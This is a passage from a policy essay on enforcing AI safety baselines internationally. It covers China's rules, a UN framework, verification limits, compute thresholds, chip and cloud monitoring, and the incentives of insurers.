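Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require tests for catastrophic risk and make developers maintain safety frameworks. This should be easier there than in a country with no required assessment, because officials could add the tests to one that companies already have to pass. If they also set a pass mark, China would have a stricter minimum than California. But the current rules apply to services for the public, so models that a company uses only internally would need a separate rule.

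Many governments lack the means to enforce a safety baseline. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Results for open-source AI governance were similarly poor. Most countries were better prepared in institutions than in technical testing, which suggests many could receive a developer's safety report but would struggle to check it.

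Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. A common framework would address the problem in the two-team model, where a minimum safety standard that binds only the leading team can help a less careful rival win. But a year is a short time for countries that start so far apart to agree, and governments could meet the deadline with another list of principles.

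Compliance would be hard to verify even with a strong text. Barnett notes that countries may refuse to let rivals inspect military data centres, and that inspectors can't confirm that a government has deleted every copy of a dangerous model. A limit on future training is therefore easier to verify than a promise to give up an existing model.

A sensible first step would be for the countries with the largest data centres to exchange reports of serious incidents and agree on a few common tests, without waiting for every UN member. Governments can also impose conditions on their own markets, as the EU does with any covered company that offers a model there. That gives foreign companies a reason to comply, but it has little effect on a developer that releases its model weights for free and sells nothing in the country.

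### Whether covering a few large developers is enough

One reply to these problems is that governments don't need to regulate every developer yet. In a June 2026 essay quoted in the California committee's analysis, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed compulsory outside testing for models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

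There is a good case for starting with these companies, because the most dangerous new abilities will probably appear first in the largest models, and a handful of developers train most of those. Qualified assessors are scarce, so sending them to hundreds of small firms could leave them less time for the companies that matter most. Rahman's figures also suggest that a secret project to match the largest training runs would cost billions.

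A baseline that covers only large developers works only until others catch up. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, a company with a hundredth of the computation used for today's frontier models could match them in two years. An open-weight release could spread the same capability sooner. The baseline for large developers should therefore come first, along with a rule on publishing dangerous weights that applies to developers of any size. Regulators could use tests at the large companies to learn which abilities to look for in the next open-weight models.

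### Chips, cloud services, funders and insurers

Another reply is that regulators can enforce a baseline through the businesses developers depend on. Chips are the most promising place to start. A few factories make virtually all advanced AI chips, and Barnett reports that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Governments could require chip makers to record their buyers and data centres to report very large training runs.

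Limits on a data centre's speed can support a limit on the total operations used in training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares several proposals, one of which would require a licence or monitoring for any group of chips that performs more than 10¹⁸ operations a second. Just below that speed, a developer would need over three years of continuous computing to reach 10²⁶ operations. However, the proposals would ban training at different thresholds, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

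Cloud companies could check customers in a similar way. Before renting out thousands of chips for several months, a provider could ask for evidence that the customer had met the minimum. A customer might split the work among several providers, so the providers would have to report large rentals to one regulator. The check would cover start-ups that own no data centre, but not a company such as Google that trains on its own machines.

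A safety baseline is hard to enforce on models that are already public. Someone who needs only a few chips to run a model looks like millions of other customers, and watching all of them would be far more intrusive than inspecting a few hundred large data centres. Research funders can reach university groups that use little computing power, as the DNA rules did, but they can't impose rules on privately funded developers.

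Insurers could require an audit before they cover a developer, or charge careless developers more. But the size of the policy limits their incentive to do so. Suppose an insurer covers losses up to $500 million, and better safeguards would cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.1%. The insurer's expected payout would fall by $4.5 million a year, whether the disaster would cost $500 million or $50 billion. The insurer would have no financial reason to discount the premium by more than that, so a developer might find the safeguards too expensive even when they were well worth the money to the public. The developer could also go without insurance unless the law required it.
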